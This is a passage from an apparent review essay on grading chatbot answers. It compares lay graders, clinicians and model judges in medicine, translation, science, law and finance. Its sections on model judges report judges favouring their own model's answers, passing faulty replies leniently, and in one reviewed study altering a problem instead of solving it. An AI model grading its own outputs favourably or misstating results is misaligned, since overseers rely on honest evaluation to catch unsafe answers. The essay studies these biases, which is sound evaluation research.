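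Length can't explain this result, because all three sets of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. Readability is a more likely explanation. Participants rated their understanding of GPT-3's answers at about 4.5 out of 5, whether or not the answers were accurate, and of the doctors' answers at 3.97. Some of the doctors had typed in a hurry, and one reply about taping an athlete's fingers is full of misspellings. Another question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". To a reader with no medical knowledge, GPT-3's answer sounds cautious and reasonable, with no sign that the operation is the wrong one.

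Participants also had little sense of when they were wrong. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The accuracy labels in this study may be unreliable, however. The physicians who set them appear to have known that GPT-3 had written the answers. Three of them also rated the doctors' answers and scored GPT-3's much lower, but six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Knowing the source may therefore have led the physicians to rate some acceptable answers as low-accuracy. An answer could also be placed in the low-accuracy group with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes", which doesn't imply that it was dangerous. The lay graders could therefore have detected more than 13% of the seriously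 wrong answers. They were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and someone with a real illness might read more carefully or be more eager to believe the answer.

Systems several generations newer than GPT-3 make fewer outright errors, and their answers differ more subtly, which should make lay grading harder. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians rated the answers on qualities including accuracy and potential harm, and ten lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and practical they were. The physicians rated the systems clearly differently, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three favourably, with little difference in their scores.

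The study included only ten lay people, most of them young, and did not ask them about harm. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which may have created some of the differences that the physicians saw. Among ChatGPT's answers, the ones that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. A grader who treats ease of reading as a sign of quality would therefore tend to favor the worse answers.

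Length has a similar effect, though the clearest evidence comes from a model judge. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts in dietetics and 25 in mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each answered them, and GPT-4 judged which answer was better. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists also compared the answers in their own fields, as did ten lay people per field.

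| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with lay graders | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance with two options. The written reasons suggest that they disagreed partly because GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, whereas the experts often preferred the shorter. One psychologist approved of a brief list of symptoms because more information could feed the reader's worry if they had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Experts also objected to dangers that GPT-4 overlooked. Another psychologist called an answer "Like harmful, bad" because it told the user what disorder they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

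The published comparison doesn't establish whether lay graders favor detailed answers as GPT-4 does, because it covers only their overall choices, not their reasons. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models resemble lay users because developers tune them largely on lay preferences. The comparison also leaves out how often lay graders agreed with the experts. If each group's choice on a prompt counts as one verdict, lay graders and psychologists could have agreed on anywhere from 40% to 80% of the mental health prompts. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with experts by four percentage points in each field and lowered its agreement with lay graders by the same amount, but four points is only one prompt out of 25. The study is best read as early evidence that a model judge and a lay grader can agree for reasons unrelated to safety, and the model it tested is now long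 out of date. Because the study measured preference, it can't show how many harmful answers either of them would have caught.

A well-presented answer can sway experts too. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' votes. But unlike lay graders, experts who stop to check a claim can compare it with what they know about the subject.

### Not knowing what is missing

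Errors of omission are even harder for a lay grader to detect, because there is no statement to check. A lay grader could confirm every statement in the reply about the feverish baby by searching the web, and come away more confident that the reply was safe. The same problem occurs outside medicine. For example, someone who can't read the original language can't tell that a translation has dropped a sentence.

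Asking graders whether a reply is complete doesn't show whether they noticed the omission that matters. In one example from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician and a model judge both marked a reply as incomplete. The clinician objected that it didn't warn the user to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model judge's explanation cited missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A tick box alone would have recorded the two as agreeing, and would do the same for a lay grader who ticked "incomplete" out of general unease.

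If missing knowledge is the main obstacle, graders with more training should find more errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) offers rare evidence on this, although all three of its graders were doctors. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" grader had four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, had 23. The graders compared answers to 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to an advice service in Hannover. Each question had one answer from the service's physicians and one from ChatGPT 3.5.

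| | Beginner (1 year) | Advanced (4 years) | Expert (23 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers flagged as containing an error, of 70 | 32 | 23 | 39 |
| Physicians' answers flagged as containing an error, of 70 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Times the grader preferred the physicians' answer, of 70 | 69 | 68 | 70 |

The expert flagged the most errors in both sets, but the grader with four years' experience flagged fewer of ChatGPT's answers than the grader with one year. Krichevsky and colleagues write that the detection rates reflected the graders' expertise, which holds for the expert but not for the other two. With only one grader at each level, the lower count could mean that the four-year grader was less inclined to object. No one established which flags were correct, so a longer list of errors might include more false alarms.

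The expert flagged three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did (12 against 4), but only about 1.2 times as many of ChatGPT's. The graders' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors in the physicians' answers, and the three most serious problems that a separate reviewer picked out in those answers were all omissions. One answer, for example, didn't mention that taking aspirin with the blood thinner tinzaparin increases the risk of bleeding. ChatGPT's worst errors were false statements, such as describing the insulin product Actrapid as a painkiller. A junior doctor can recognise that mistake, and a careful lay person could find it by looking up the name. A grader has to expect a warning about bleeding to notice that it's missing from an otherwise correct answer. The numbers are small, but they suggest that experience matters most for detecting omissions.

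The three doctors almost always agreed on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.943, but alpha was only 0.486 on whether an answer contained an error. Someone can therefore rank two answers as an expert would but find different faults in them or miss some. The chatbot's answers were more than twice as long, at a median of 186 words against 77, but even the beginner did not favour them for it. This may not reflect better judgement, because all three graders could tell which answers came from ChatGPT at least 98% of the time, despite the attempt to conceal it, and they may have looked for mistakes in those answers.

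### What lay graders judge well

Lay graders set the standard for whether an answer is clear and whether readers know what to do next. If most members of the public can't follow an answer, it is unclear, whatever a specialist thinks of the wording. Experts can only guess at how the public will respond, as the psychologists did when they worried about overwhelming the reader. Afolabi and colleagues found a negative link between accuracy and ease of understanding. This is a good reason to collect lay ratings alongside expert ones, because accurate advice can also hurt people who misunderstand it.

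Lay graders are also fairly good at recognising comfort. They caught 86% of the cases that both experts marked as soothing, but their false positives make a lay verdict of "soothing" less trustworthy than one of "not soothing". For endorsement, the positive verdict is the more trustworthy one. Lay graders seldom flagged endorsement where both experts saw none, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that endorsement is absent.

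Lay graders would probably catch obvious dangers, such as advice to mix cleaning products or ignore crushing chest pain, because these are common knowledge. None of these studies tested this by planting such answers. Recent chatbots probably produce few of them, so even graders who catch every one may flag little, and a low rate of lay flags would be weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Whether averaging many lay graders helps

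Lay graders are cheap enough to hire in large numbers, and the usual defence of using them is that individual mistakes cancel out. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts how reliable an average will be. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single lay grader had a reliability of 0.29 for soothing, so averaging the ratings of ten graders per reply would raise reliability to 0.80. For endorsement, a single grader's reliability was only 0.08, and reaching 0.80 would take 46 graders. That estimate is optimistic because the confidence interval around 0.08 includes zero, and averaging cannot improve ratings that contain no signal.

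Lay graders do seem to detect endorsement to some extent, however. Averaging three graders with a reliability of 0.08 each gives a reliability of about 0.21, so the average shouldn't correlate with anything else at much above 0.46, the square root of 0.21. The lay average for endorsement reached a kappa of 0.41 with the expert average, which is close to that limit. These estimates are rough and come from overlapping but different sets of replies, but they suggest that much of the lay graders' trouble with endorsement was noise, which more graders could reduce.

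Reliability only means that another crowd of lay graders would give similar scores. Whether a bigger crowd would catch more problems depends on whether graders tend to miss the same ones. The 60% sensitivity fits two very different situations. In the first, each grader has about a 57% chance of noticing any given instance, independently of the others. A majority vote among three graders then catches 60% of instances, among fifteen roughly 70%, and among 101 more than 90%. In the second, everyone notices the same 60% of instances and misses the rest, so adding graders doesn't raise the figure. A single majority figure can't distinguish these situations, but publishing how many graders flagged each instance would help to separate them.

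Averaging can also make detection worse. If three in ten lay people know that a fever in a seven-week-old baby is an emergency, a majority of three randomly chosen graders would fail the reply about 22% of the time, and a majority of fifteen only 5% of the time, because the uninformed are more likely to outvote the informed in a larger group. If a single objection were enough to fail a reply, the larger panel would do better, since fifteen graders would almost certainly include someone who knows the rule. But if each grader also objected to one harmless reply in ten, the panel of fifteen would fail 79% of harmless replies. It would be more practical to collect the graders' reasons and have an expert review the minority objections, which would make use of what the informed graders know without accepting every complaint.

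Shared beliefs are the hardest case for lay grading because the errors they cause aren't random. The 100 participants in the first phase of *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* worked on one campus in Bangalore, in jobs ranging from research to cleaning. They chose between guideline-based advice and the treatment that local doctors often give: antibiotics for a cold, an injection for a tension headache, and an antidiarrhoeal drug for an 18-month-old child. A slight majority chose the customary treatment, reflecting what many of them had come to expect from medical care. Asking 10,000 people with the same experience would measure that expectation more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal that the drug is wrong for the child.

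Adding information did change people's choices. The researchers showed another 100 participants the same guideline-based advice with a short explanation, for example that antidiarrhoeal drugs act quickly but aren't recommended for children under two. Preferences moved towards the safer advice among both more and less educated participants. This supports the view that participants had lacked knowledge rather than care or intelligence. It also shows that a lay judgment can depend heavily on one sentence in the reply being judged, and these participants would have had no better way to check that sentence if it had been false.

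## How closely model judges match clinicians, and which way they err

The rule about antidiarrhoeal drugs was probably in a model judge's training text, which gives the judge an advantage over lay graders who have never heard of it. Researchers usually test whether judges use such knowledge by comparing their verdicts with clinicians' on the same answers. The verdicts often agree closely, but mostly on tasks where the judge also receives detailed criteria, medical guidance or the right answer.

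### What the averages cover

In their review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues summarised three measures of agreement between model judges and experts.

| Measure | Studies behind the figure | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Correlation with expert scores | 13 | 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.94 |

Each median rests on fewer than a tenth of the studies. The rows also draw on partly different studies, so the median kappa isn't the median agreement corrected for chance. One study that reported both had a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59, because most of the ratings were the same. The medians may also overstate how well model judges generally match experts, since researchers have less reason to publish a judge that matched them badly.

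Model judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones. In one study, a judge checked 13,290 statements in hospital summaries against patients' records and reached 89% agreement. In another study, on mental-health counselling, agreement was 73%. Narrow questions leave the judge and the expert less room to apply different standards. Experts also tend to agree more with one another on them, which raises the score a good judge can reach. And a judge that has the patient's record only needs to compare two texts, without relying on its own medical knowledge.

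The lowest agreement in the review, however, was 0.66, on a narrow task in which the judge labelled matches between biomedical terms as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Two studies of safety in mental-health conversations reported very different correlations, 0.94 on one part of a safety rubric and 0.48 on counselling replies. Li and colleagues know of no large study that varied the judge's design while keeping the clinical task fixed, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the task and how much from the model or the criteria.

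The averages are weak evidence about harm specifically. Of the 54 studies on clinical decision support, the largest group in the review, only five dealt mainly with clinical safety and quality. Models that agree with humans on ordinary material may also agree with them less on faulty material. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 for unaltered concepts but 0.24 for concepts researchers had tampered with.

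### Ratings of harm

In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models to rate 1,080 answers that four smaller models had written to health questions from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Three annotators with medical or public health training rated each answer on eight qualities, and their median rating served as the reference standard. The judge models saw each question and answer but no reference answer.

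| Quality rated | Average accuracy of the five judges | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% | 95% and 99% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% | 93% and 97% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% | 57% and 93% |
| Extent of harm | 70% | 41% and 91% |
| Missing content | 68% | 13% and 89% |
| Empathy | 49% | 30% and 61% |

Extent of harm was among the hardest qualities to rate, along with missing content and empathy. Some judges overestimated harm and others underestimated it. The judge with 13% accuracy on missing content probably reported gaps in almost every answer.

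Even the high scores may not reflect much skill. On several qualities, nearly all the answers received the same label, so a judge could score well by always choosing it. Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, a model built for grading, have identical published accuracies on all eight qualities, including 91% for extent of harm. Unless this is a copying error, the most likely explanation is that both gave the most common label nearly every time. Diekmann and colleagues acknowledge that these skewed labels make it hard to tell whether a judge would detect rare problems.

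They partly addressed this by having ChatGPT write 35 plausible but false answers. The judges recognised almost all of them as contrary to scientific consensus. They missed one that said Kyasanur Forest disease spreads through unpasteurised milk, which is true of better-known infections such as brucellosis. The judges could detect false statements, but the test didn't include answers that were dangerous because of what they left out, and the judges weren't asked how much harm an answer would do. All five models are old by current standards.

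Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested stronger models in a setting where local knowledge matters. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions simulating requests for clinical advice, and local clinicians and five language models answered them. Six general practitioners from a district hospital rated about 3,000 responses from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Two of them rated each response independently and then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Five model judges rated the same responses using the same criteria and four examples that had already been scored.

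Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, was equivalent on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Combining several judges raised the best result to five criteria.

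The direction of error depended on the model. Gemini was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. The odds of giving a higher rating were 5.81 times the clinicians' for Gemini and 0.33 times the clinicians' for GPT-5. If clinicians gave a response at least a 4 half the time, these figures imply that Gemini would do so about 85% of the time and GPT-5 about 25%. A developer could therefore make the same chatbot look safe or unsafe by choosing a different judge.

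The study tested equivalence on average scores, so a judge could pass while giving low scores to different responses than the clinicians did. This seems to have happened to some extent, since weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. Because the judges agreed with each other more than with the clinicians, a second model's agreement would have been weak confirmation of the first model's verdict.

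Two of the eleven criteria cover how severe any harm could be and how likely it is. Williams and colleagues do not discuss the results for either separately, so "four of eleven" doesn't show how well the judges assessed harm. They do discuss demographic bias, the criterion on which every judge failed. Nearly all the judges gave every response a perfect score, although the clinicians had found some bias. Ignorance of Rwanda doesn't fully explain this, because the judges did better on a related criterion, understanding of the local context. They might have done better still if the prompt had included Rwandan clinical guidelines.

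A judge can also catch most harmful replies but agree poorly with the reference standard if it flags many harmless ones too. MHSafeEval, a test of safety in mental-health conversations, reports high recall (another name for sensitivity) but kappas of only 0.33 to 0.39. Such a judge could help select replies for a clinician to check, but it would overestimate how often a chatbot causes harm.

### Where judges come close to physicians

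The strongest result in favour of model judges comes from the Mayo Clinic, a group of US hospitals. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that answered questions from 112 surgical patients. Two physicians independently classified each of 1,285 interactions and settled disagreements through discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

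The judge followed the same steps as the physicians. It decided whether the question was within the chatbot's scope, and then whether the chatbot had answered or declined it properly. Its prompt contained worked examples and rules for borderline cases, which the researchers had refined on 132 simulated questions. The judge also received the clinical guidance that the chatbot had retrieved and could consult a separate knowledge base.

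The model judge caught 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered incorrect, or 90%, and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct ones, or 5%. Kappa was 0.84 for correct versus incorrect and 0.85 for the full four-way classification. The judge flagged 372 responses, slightly more than the physicians, so there was no sign of leniency. In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge's stated reason was that the response was incomplete or not specific enough.

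The kappa depends partly on how often this chatbot was wrong. The physicians judged 28% of its responses incorrect. If only 3% had been incorrect and the judge had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would have fallen to about 0.47, and roughly two in three of the judge's flags would have been false alarms. "Incorrect" is also broader than "harmful", since it includes needless referrals to emergency services and replies to questions that the chatbot should have declined.

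In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp and colleagues also found near parity, on a much simpler task. The German benchmark, MedQADE, uses exam questions with one gap to fill, such as the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Five models supplied the answers, and nine model judges marked each one correct or incorrect, using a sample answer as a reference.

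On 200 of the questions, Philipp and colleagues compared each judge with the consensus of ten physicians, and each physician with the consensus of the other nine. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 and the physicians averaged 0.709, a difference well within the margin of error. But Gemini 3 Flash was the best of nine judges, and the other eight had kappas between 0.33 and 0.62.

The physicians in this study judged whether a word or short phrase was correct. The task did not require working out what a patient might do with the answer or what was missing from a long reply. Philipp and colleagues state that their results do not establish clinical safety.

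### When the question is incomplete

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the physician Koyar Afrasyab studied how models judge replies to incomplete messages, a task with no answer key. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50, and the same four models then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing. For example, if a parent's message about a baby's fever broke off before giving the baby's age, a reply asking for the age would pass and one giving confident advice would fail.

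Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab also graded 50 of the replies, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician passed 26 of the 50 (52%), and the other passed 35 (70%). The judges passed between 66% and 84%. The published error counts also show how many of the replies each clinician failed were also failed by the judges.

| Grader | Replies passed, of 50 | Caught, of the 24 that the stricter clinician failed | Caught, of the 15 that the more lenient clinician failed |
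|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 12 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33 | 15 | 10 |
| The other clinician | | 13 | 13 |

All four model judges were significantly more permissive than the stricter of the two clinicians. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the more lenient clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. Grok and Gemini caught about as many of the failures the stricter clinician identified as the more lenient clinician did.

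A judge and a clinician can pass similar numbers of replies but fail different ones. Gemini passed 36 replies and the more lenient clinician passed 35, but Gemini passed eight of the 15 that this clinician failed. The stricter clinician passed only two of those 15, partly because they failed more replies overall. Even the 31 replies that all four judges passed included eight that the stricter clinician failed and five that the more lenient clinician failed.

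The sample is small, as the 50 graded replies came from only 33 distinct messages. The way Afrasyab shortened the messages also created some odd cases. In an audit of the 33 messages, Afrasyab found that 24 broke off mid-word and 14 were still answerable. Seven were administrative or rewriting tasks, for which expressing uncertainty isn't the right test.

These flaws don't necessarily exaggerate the leniency. Across all 50 replies, the judges' average pass rate was 21 percentage points higher than the pass rate by majority vote of the three human graders. The gap was 29 points on the 28 replies to clinical questions that actually lacked necessary information. But it was also 27 points on replies to messages cut off mid-word and only four points on replies to messages that ended naturally, though there were just 12 of these. Some of the gap may therefore come from judges overlooking obvious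 cut-offs, which are less common in real patients' messages than missing facts.

Another limitation is that Afrasyab designed the study, carried out the audit and was one of the three human graders. The comparisons with each independent clinician avoid this problem, and in them all four model judges were still more permissive than the stricter clinician.

### Judges that grade their own answers

The same study shows how self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, can change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, which placed it second of the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of its replies as overconfident, which placed it third. It also came third when all four judges voted, and when Afrasyab removed any one of them.

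Part of this 16-point gap reflects leniency rather than self-preference, because GPT-5.5 also graded the other models' replies generously. After subtracting that leniency, Afrasyab estimated a gap of about 11 points, but the estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was too uncertain to rule out zero. Across all four models, the link between sharing a judge's provider and receiving higher marks was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This was the smallest p-value the test could have produced, because there are only 24 ways to pair each of the four judges with a different model as its "own".

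Philipp and colleagues found a similar pattern on the German exam questions. Four of five judges passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families passed those same answers. The exception, Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers four points less often. Because the judges were grading identical answers, differences in quality can't explain the gaps. But the calculation doesn't subtract each judge's general leniency, so some of the apparent self-preference may be leniency that the judge applies to all answers.

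A model judge can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. If a model has learned a false claim about a drug, it may repeat the claim in its answer and then mark it as correct when grading. Hiding which model wrote the answer wouldn't prevent this. A judge from another developer would help only if it hadn't learned the same error, and models trained on much of the same text may well share some errors.

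People can also favour responses from their own group. In Rwanda, clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for responses written by other clinicians. When models rated responses from their own model families, the equivalent figures were 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5. Williams and colleagues treat this as bias, but the clinicians may also have recognised advice that suited local practice.

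At the Mayo Clinic, the chatbot and its judge both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the judge was slightly stricter than the physicians. Explicit rules and independent guidance may have limited the judge's bias toward its own model's answers. But Collaco and colleagues didn't test a judge from another model family, so we don't know whether one would have caught some of the 35 incorrect responses that Gemini passed.

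### Verdicts without abstention

If a grader admits to not knowing whether an answer is right, the developer knows to ask someone else. Philipp and colleagues let both physicians and model judges abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on no more than 0.5% of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained.

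Gemini 3 Flash, one of those two, disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of answers and flagged none of those verdicts as possibly wrong. A system that sent answers to a physician only when the judge abstained would have sent none of these.

Rare abstention isn't necessarily a fault. A physician may abstain on a question from another specialty, whereas a model has been trained on text about all of them. Abstaining more often would help only if judges did so on answers they were likely to get wrong. The weaker judges show little sign of this. Qwen3-4B abstained on 4.9% of answers to the easiest questions and 3.6% of answers to the hardest, whereas physicians abstained more often on the hardest.

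*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* cites the German study by Philipp and colleagues as evidence that model judges lack clinical caution, but their own conclusion is narrower. The study shows how often the judges used the abstention option, but not whether the models had some internal sense of uncertainty or whether abstentions would have coincided with their mistakes.

### Why judges pass faulty answers

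A grader normally passes an answer when it finds nothing wrong with it, so a judge that lacks a rule, or doesn't recall it at the right moment, will tend to pass answers that break it. False beliefs can also cause false alarms, but missing knowledge rarely does. This difference would explain why Fox and colleagues found judges much worse at detecting deletions than false statements.

Williams and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about omissions, suggesting that judges are better at identifying important missing information than at spotting irrelevant information. Their evidence is that judges' average scores were closer to the clinicians' for omissions than for irrelevant content. But a judge can match the clinicians' average without noticing the particular omission that makes a response dangerous, so the omissions that Fox and colleagues planted are a more direct test.

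Model judges can also mistake length for quality. In Rwanda, a response that was one standard deviation longer than average had 3.38 times the odds of a higher rating from Gemini and 2.57 times the odds from Claude, compared with 1.20 times from the clinicians. If each grader gave top marks to half of the average-length responses, Gemini would give them to about 77% of the longer ones, Claude to 72% and the clinicians to 55%. The prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the ratings. GPT-5 showed no more length bias than the clinicians and was the only model judge that wasn't too lenient about irrelevant content.

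Li and colleagues describe related errors in other studies, where judges rewarded fluent writing despite factual mistakes and took clear organisation for completeness. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models pick up lay people's tastes in training. If so, a model judge would tend to be lenient towards polished answers that also persuade lay graders.

Sometimes a judge is lenient only because it sets the pass mark too low. Li and colleagues cite a model that graded medical students generously until its users told it to be strict. Changing the pass mark can correct a judge's average score, but it can't make the judge detect a danger it has overlooked. On the incomplete questions, for example, Gemini's pass rate already matched the more lenient clinician's, even though Gemini passed more than half of the answers that clinician failed. Stricter instructions would have pushed the two pass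 rates apart.

A judge can also misread its task. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, judges checking diagnosis codes confused long-standing conditions with new ones, which made the system under test look more accurate than it was. In another, a judge altered a matching problem rather than solving it as given. None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so how much each contributes to leniency is unknown.

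### Comparing parity with leniency

The studies that found close agreement and those that found larger gaps set their judges different tasks.

| Study | What the judge decided | What the judge received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaco and colleagues | Whether a chatbot handled a surgical patient's question properly | Detailed rules, examples and clinical guidance | Kappa 0.85, slightly stricter than physicians |
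| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short exam answer was correct | Marking rules, examples and a sample answer | Best judge 0.694, physicians 0.709 |
| Williams and colleagues | Eleven qualities of a clinical response, each from 1 to 5 | General criteria and four scored examples | Best judge equivalent on four criteria, direction of error varied by model |
| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | Whether a reply allowed for missing information | One general criterion | All four judges more lenient than the stricter clinician |

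Agreement was closest where the judge had the most help, although the studies also used different models, clinicians and measures, which may explain some of the difference. Williams and colleagues suggest that a similar difference in help explains why their results were so much worse than those for HealthBench, where a model grader did about as well as physicians. The HealthBench grader checked whether a response met criteria specific to each case, such as naming the right drug and dose. In the Rwanda study, the judges had to work out for themselves what good advice would contain and then rate the response on a five-point scale.

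*Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, describes one project in which a GPT-4o judge scored medical answers from 0 to 3. Its average error was 1.20 points with the initial prompt, 0.94 after the developers added examples and 0.62 with detailed scoring guidelines. The review also reports that the judge flagged an answer for wrongly including drugs that aren't for asthma, an error the human reviewers had missed. Some disagreements counted against a judge may therefore be the clinicians' mistakes.

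The parity results are good evidence that a model can apply a standard that clinicians have spelled out, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a danger nobody has listed, as it would have to with the reply about the feverish baby. In the other two studies, the model judges did not always err towards leniency. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians in Rwanda, while GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of the incomplete questions.

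Even when a model judge agrees closely with clinicians, the consequences depend on which errors it still makes. A false alarm takes some of a clinician's time, but a dangerous answer that the judge passes may reach patients. Collaco and colleagues reviewed the reasons for their judge's 50 false alarms, but not the 35 incorrect responses it passed. A vague reply about scars and a missed sign of infection would each count as one error in their totals.

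## Grading outside medicine: science, code, law and misuse risk

Lawyers, chemists and financial analysts also give long answers whose faults an outsider can't easily see, so studies in their fields can test whether the medical findings hold more widely. Most of these studies have graders judge whether an answer is correct or meets a professional's criteria, and few have them judge harm.

### Lay graders in translation and science

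Machine translation researchers ran into the limits of lay grading before chatbots were common. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-score the leading systems from WMT 2020, an annual translation competition that had used crowd workers. The translators read whole documents and marked each error by type and severity. They ranked the systems very differently from the crowd and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. The crowd had used a simpler form, so the professionals' training may not explain the whole difference. The organisers of WMT's contest for automatic metrics adopted professional error marking as their reference standard the following year.

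Looking things up doesn't make up for missing expertise either, at least on hard science questions. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues collected 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the question's field answered 65% correctly. Highly educated people from other fields had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average, but answered 34% correctly. Guessing would have given 25%.

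Models have since done far better on this kind of question. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, and *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 87.0% for GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the questions. A current model may therefore know much more chemistry than any lay grader and most scientists in other fields. But a grader has to decide whether a long answer does what it should, and GPQA only tests picking the right answer from four.

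### Experts and model judges on the same criteria

ProfBench tests that second ability. Thirty-eight professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, like those they might give a junior colleague, and about 15 to 60 criteria for each. Each task's writer marked reports by three models against every criterion. Two others with the same expertise re-marked 1,127 of the 7,347 verdicts, and agreement was excellent, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two graders) of 0.912. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 models as judges on half the data. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 0.792.

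In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts and three model judges graded replies by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 law and finance tasks. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, each had an average agreement (kappa) of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that these two judges were on a par with experts.

The two benchmarks seem to disagree about how good model judges are, but the judges did about equally well on both. If two graders mark the same share of criteria as met, macro-F1 and kappa have a simple relationship:

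macro-F1 = (1 + κ) / 2

A macro-F1 of 0.792 therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58, close to the 0.60 in law and finance. But the experts' agreement with each other differed, so judging of roughly the same quality counts as expert-level where experts agree at 0.589 and falls far short where they agree at 0.912.

It isn't clear why experts agreed so much more in ProfBench than in PRBench. Reviewers marked 41.4% of ProfBench's criteria as needing improvement at some stage, and this review may have removed vague ones. But PRBench's criteria were also checked independently, and experts agreed that 93.9% of them were valid. Experts evidently find it easier to agree that a criterion is sensible than to agree on whether a reply meets it.

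Results by field suggest that a lack of knowledge wasn't always what limited the judges' scores. The table gives macro-F1 (0 to 100) for four of the ProfBench judges.

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 86.8 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
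| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did much worse than GPT-5 in physics but slightly better than GPT-5 at high effort in chemistry and finance. If a lack of chemical knowledge had limited the judges, GPT-5 should have been well ahead in chemistry. The judges may have been limited by seeing only the report and a single criterion, without the original task or the writer's reasons for the criterion. The chemistry and finance labels may also have been less consistent than the overall kappa suggests, since that figure covers all four fields together.

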